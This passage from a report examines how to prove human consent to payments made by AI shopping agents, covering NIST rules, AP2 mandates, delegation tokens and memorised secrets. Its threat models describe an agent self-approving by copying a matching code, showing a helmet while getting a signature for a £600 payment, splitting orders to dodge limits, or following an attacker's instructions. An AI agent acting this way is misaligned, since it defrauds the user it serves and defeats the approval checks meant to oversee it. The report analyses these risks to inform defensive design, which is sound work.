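The table has no column for consent because none of the five methods can prove it. A person produces the same valid signature whether they read every detail, approve by reflex, or approve after a phone call with a persuasive fraudster.

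The assumption about the phone may also fail. NIST allows both channels to end on the same device, provided that the device does not leak information between them without the person's participation. An agent that can read the screen and tap buttons could create such a leak by copying a matching number from one app to another, and so approve its own request. This would be harder for software to do if approval required pressing a physical button on a security key.

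### Rules for proving who is logging in

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, finalized in July 2025, contain the most detailed official rules. They apply to people who log in to government systems, so they do not directly govern a purchase from a shop.

NIST defines phishing resistance as a protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". This excludes any defence that depends on a person noticing a strange web address. It also excludes typed codes and mental arithmetic, because only cryptographic authentication can qualify.

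The guidelines also require what they call authentication intent. At the highest level of assurance, the person must respond explicitly to each request, for instance by pressing a button, so that malware cannot use the device without their knowledge. A camera that recognises the person's face is not always enough, since it may detect their face while they are doing something else. An explicit response is evidence that somebody acted, but not that they knew the terms of a particular payment.

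NIST no longer accepts methods in which people compare two codes and tap "approve", because people may tap without comparing them. The person must transfer the code from one device to the other, and choosing it from a short list does not count. The code must have at least six digits, and the person has ten minutes to finish. Microsoft's number matching follows the same principle, but its numbers have fewer than six digits.

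None of NIST's authenticator types covers mental challenge-response, in which a person calculates a fresh response in their head. Such a scheme would not count as a password, because NIST requires the verifier to ask for the entire password. The version of the picture scheme in which the responses form one fixed password might qualify as a password, but an observer could then reuse it on the same site.

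### Signed mandates for purchases

Payment systems normally assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the introduction to AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google created for purchases by agents. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent counts as a potential attacker. If the customer is present, buying the helmet would work like this:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed description of the purchase, including the helmet and its price.
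2. The agent prepares two authorisations, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate tells the shop what the customer is buying, and the Payment Mandate tells the payment companies what they may charge. Both contain a hash of the shop's description, so the hash will no longer match if anyone changes the price.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the customer and obtains a signature. It must run on ordinary, predictable code and cannot use a language model.
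4. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and hashes, complete the purchase and return signed receipts.

This design addresses the display claim. The surface displays what the customer is signing, so the agent can't describe the helmet to the customer while obtaining a signature for the £600 payment. AP2's *Core Concepts* says the signature typically comes from the customer's own device, and gives Android confirmation screens as examples, including new versions marked "coming soon".

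The evidence is weaker if the surface is not independent of the agent. AP2 allows one company to fill every role, so the company that runs the agent may also supply the surface. A shop may accept the customer's signature because it trusts the agent's provider, instead of checking the customer's own credential. The evidence of identity then depends on how carefully the provider checked who was using its service.

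According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a companion specification for online shops, businesses can store the mandates as evidence of consent. Under AP2, the mandates can also serve in a dispute as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That second claim goes too far, because a valid signature can show what the surface was supposed to display, but not whether the customer read it.

A customer who will be absent from the purchase signs limits in advance, such as a helmet for up to £60 within the next week. This authorisation includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it, and should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent later chooses a helmet and signs for it, and the shop checks that the purchase is within the limits.

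The customer in this case has seen the limits but not the purchase. If the limits don't mention a size, a helmet that doesn't fit will still satisfy them. The agent also writes the limits, based on its interpretation of the customer's request, so the customer has to notice any mistakes it makes at this stage to be protected from them.

AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another such authorisation until a shop has rejected the last one. This rule is meant to stop an agent from buying several things with one permission, but it relies on the agent to obey it. If the agent sent two £60 orders to different shops at the same time, each shop might find its own order within the limit.

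*Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues that addresses this kind of problem by checking that each authorisation is used only once. The paper's own protocol also reserves part of the user's total allowance before issuing a single-use credential, so two simultaneous orders can't draw on the same £60.

### Delegating authority in advance

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general way to give an agent limited authority. The method uses three digital documents called tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long. A website can then check that it is dealing with an agent, who the agent acts for, and which actions the user has allowed.

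One of their examples is a flight purchase. A user could give the agent a credit card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but the agent might make a mistake or follow an attacker's instructions. South and colleagues would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. An agent that misbehaved could still waste the budget but could not exceed it.

South and colleagues recommend limiting which accounts, files and websites an agent can use, because these are easier to list than every task it might perform. The user describes the limits in ordinary language, a language model turns them into precise rules, and the user reviews the rules. They leave the reliability of this translation to future work.

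Reviewing the rules once could spare the user many approval requests. South and colleagues warn that such requests, when there are many, can lead people to grant permission without looking properly. But the display problem remains. The user now has to check a set of rules instead of a payment, and a mistake they miss will affect every payment made under those rules.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread. The paper recommends that agents stop impersonating users. Currently, a service's log often looks the same whether the user or the agent acted. A token that names both the user and the agent would at least show that an agent was involved.

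South describes a standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, for actions that the user did not approve in advance. The agent requests permission from a server, and the server contacts the user on a separate device. The agent can continue with other work until the user answers.

The request can include a short "binding message" that explains the action, and the agent can provide this text. If the user's device shows only the agent's explanation, the £600 payment can still look like a helmet purchase, even though the message arrived through a separate channel. The text would be better evidence if the bank wrote it from the payment it was about to make.

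South considers existing standards adequate for an agent that works inside one organisation while its user is present. They are less suitable when the agent deals with several organisations or acts hours later, and shopping often involves both.

### What is in force and what is still a proposal

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. Their draft for NIST seeks public comments and sets no requirements. It focuses on agents that companies use internally and leaves consumer agents for possible later work, so the helmet purchase would be outside its initial scope.

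The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "soliciting comments". (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre.)

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* draws on those responses. It warns that people who approve requests by reflex undermine the accountability that approvals are supposed to provide. It also describes early work by FIDO, the industry group behind many passkey standards, to give agents credentials tied to their users.

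| Document or standard | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's authentication guidelines | Final since July 2025, for government systems | Proving who is logging in |
| WebAuthn | In use | Tying a login to the genuine website |
| NIST (2026) on access tokens | Final since September 2026 | Protecting the tokens that services issue |
| AP2 | Published specification, version 0.2 | Tying an approval to a purchase |
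| South and colleagues | Research proposal | Giving an agent limited authority |
| South | White paper | Problems and existing tools |
| Booth and colleagues | Draft for comment | Questions for future guidance |

The parts that are final or in wide use mostly concern logins and tokens. Those for agent payments are newer, and the evidence for them is mainly reasoning about their design. AP2's specification reports no trials, and Microsoft's studies of number matching covered logins, not payments. The important test would be to show people altered purchases on a trusted surface and count how many they refuse.

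### Keeping a memorised secret

The best argument for a memorised secret is that people lose their devices. A thief could take a phone and a security key in the same bag, leaving Hopper and Blum's traveller with only memory. Someone may also break into a device without stealing it. Malware that copies a private key can sign anything with it, but malware that watches a good mental scheme gets only a transcript. NIST's highest level of assurance guards against copying by requiring keys that cannot leave their hardware.

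Trusted devices often rely on a memorised secret. NIST allows fingerprints and faces only alongside a physical device, and says that people must always have a non-biometric alternative. This is often a PIN, which can be as short as four digits. The PIN can be much simpler than a human-computable secret because it never leaves the device, and the device limits wrong attempts. Watching the owner enter the PIN is not enough to break in, because an attacker needs both the PIN and the device.

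The case for a memorised secret is much weaker when it replaces the device. If a bank accepts mental arithmetic from customers who have lost their phones, an adversary can pretend to be one of them. If the adversary has a one in 100 chance of persuading the customer to answer a relayed challenge, its chance of getting in is at least one in 100, even if its chance of defeating the device is only one in a million.

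People also seldom practise a backup secret. Many of the workers in Bonneau and Schechter's study forgot their codes within weeks, and someone who needs a backup secret after three years, because they lost their phone, may do much worse.

People can also give a memorised secret to the agent. NIST reports that sharing personal and workplace credentials with agents has quickly become common. An agent that knows a human-computable secret can answer every challenge, and the bank can't tell its answers from the person's. People can't paste a key into a conversation, however, if the key can't leave its hardware.

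A person can also prepare for a lost device by keeping a second security key, storing printed recovery codes or using passkeys that synchronise between devices. NIST permits synchronised keys below its highest level of assurance. None of these helps a traveller who has lost everything and can't reach another device of their own, so memory is still useful in that case.

Even then, the traveller has to borrow a computer, and that computer can change a request just as the agent did. A memorised secret is therefore better suited to reporting a lost or stolen phone than to making a payment. NIST requires services to disable a device as soon as its owner reports it lost or stolen. If the borrowed computer interferes with the report, the thief may have longer to use the phone, but the report does not authorise a payment. When the traveller is making a payment, the same interference could lead their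 correct answers to send the money to a stranger.
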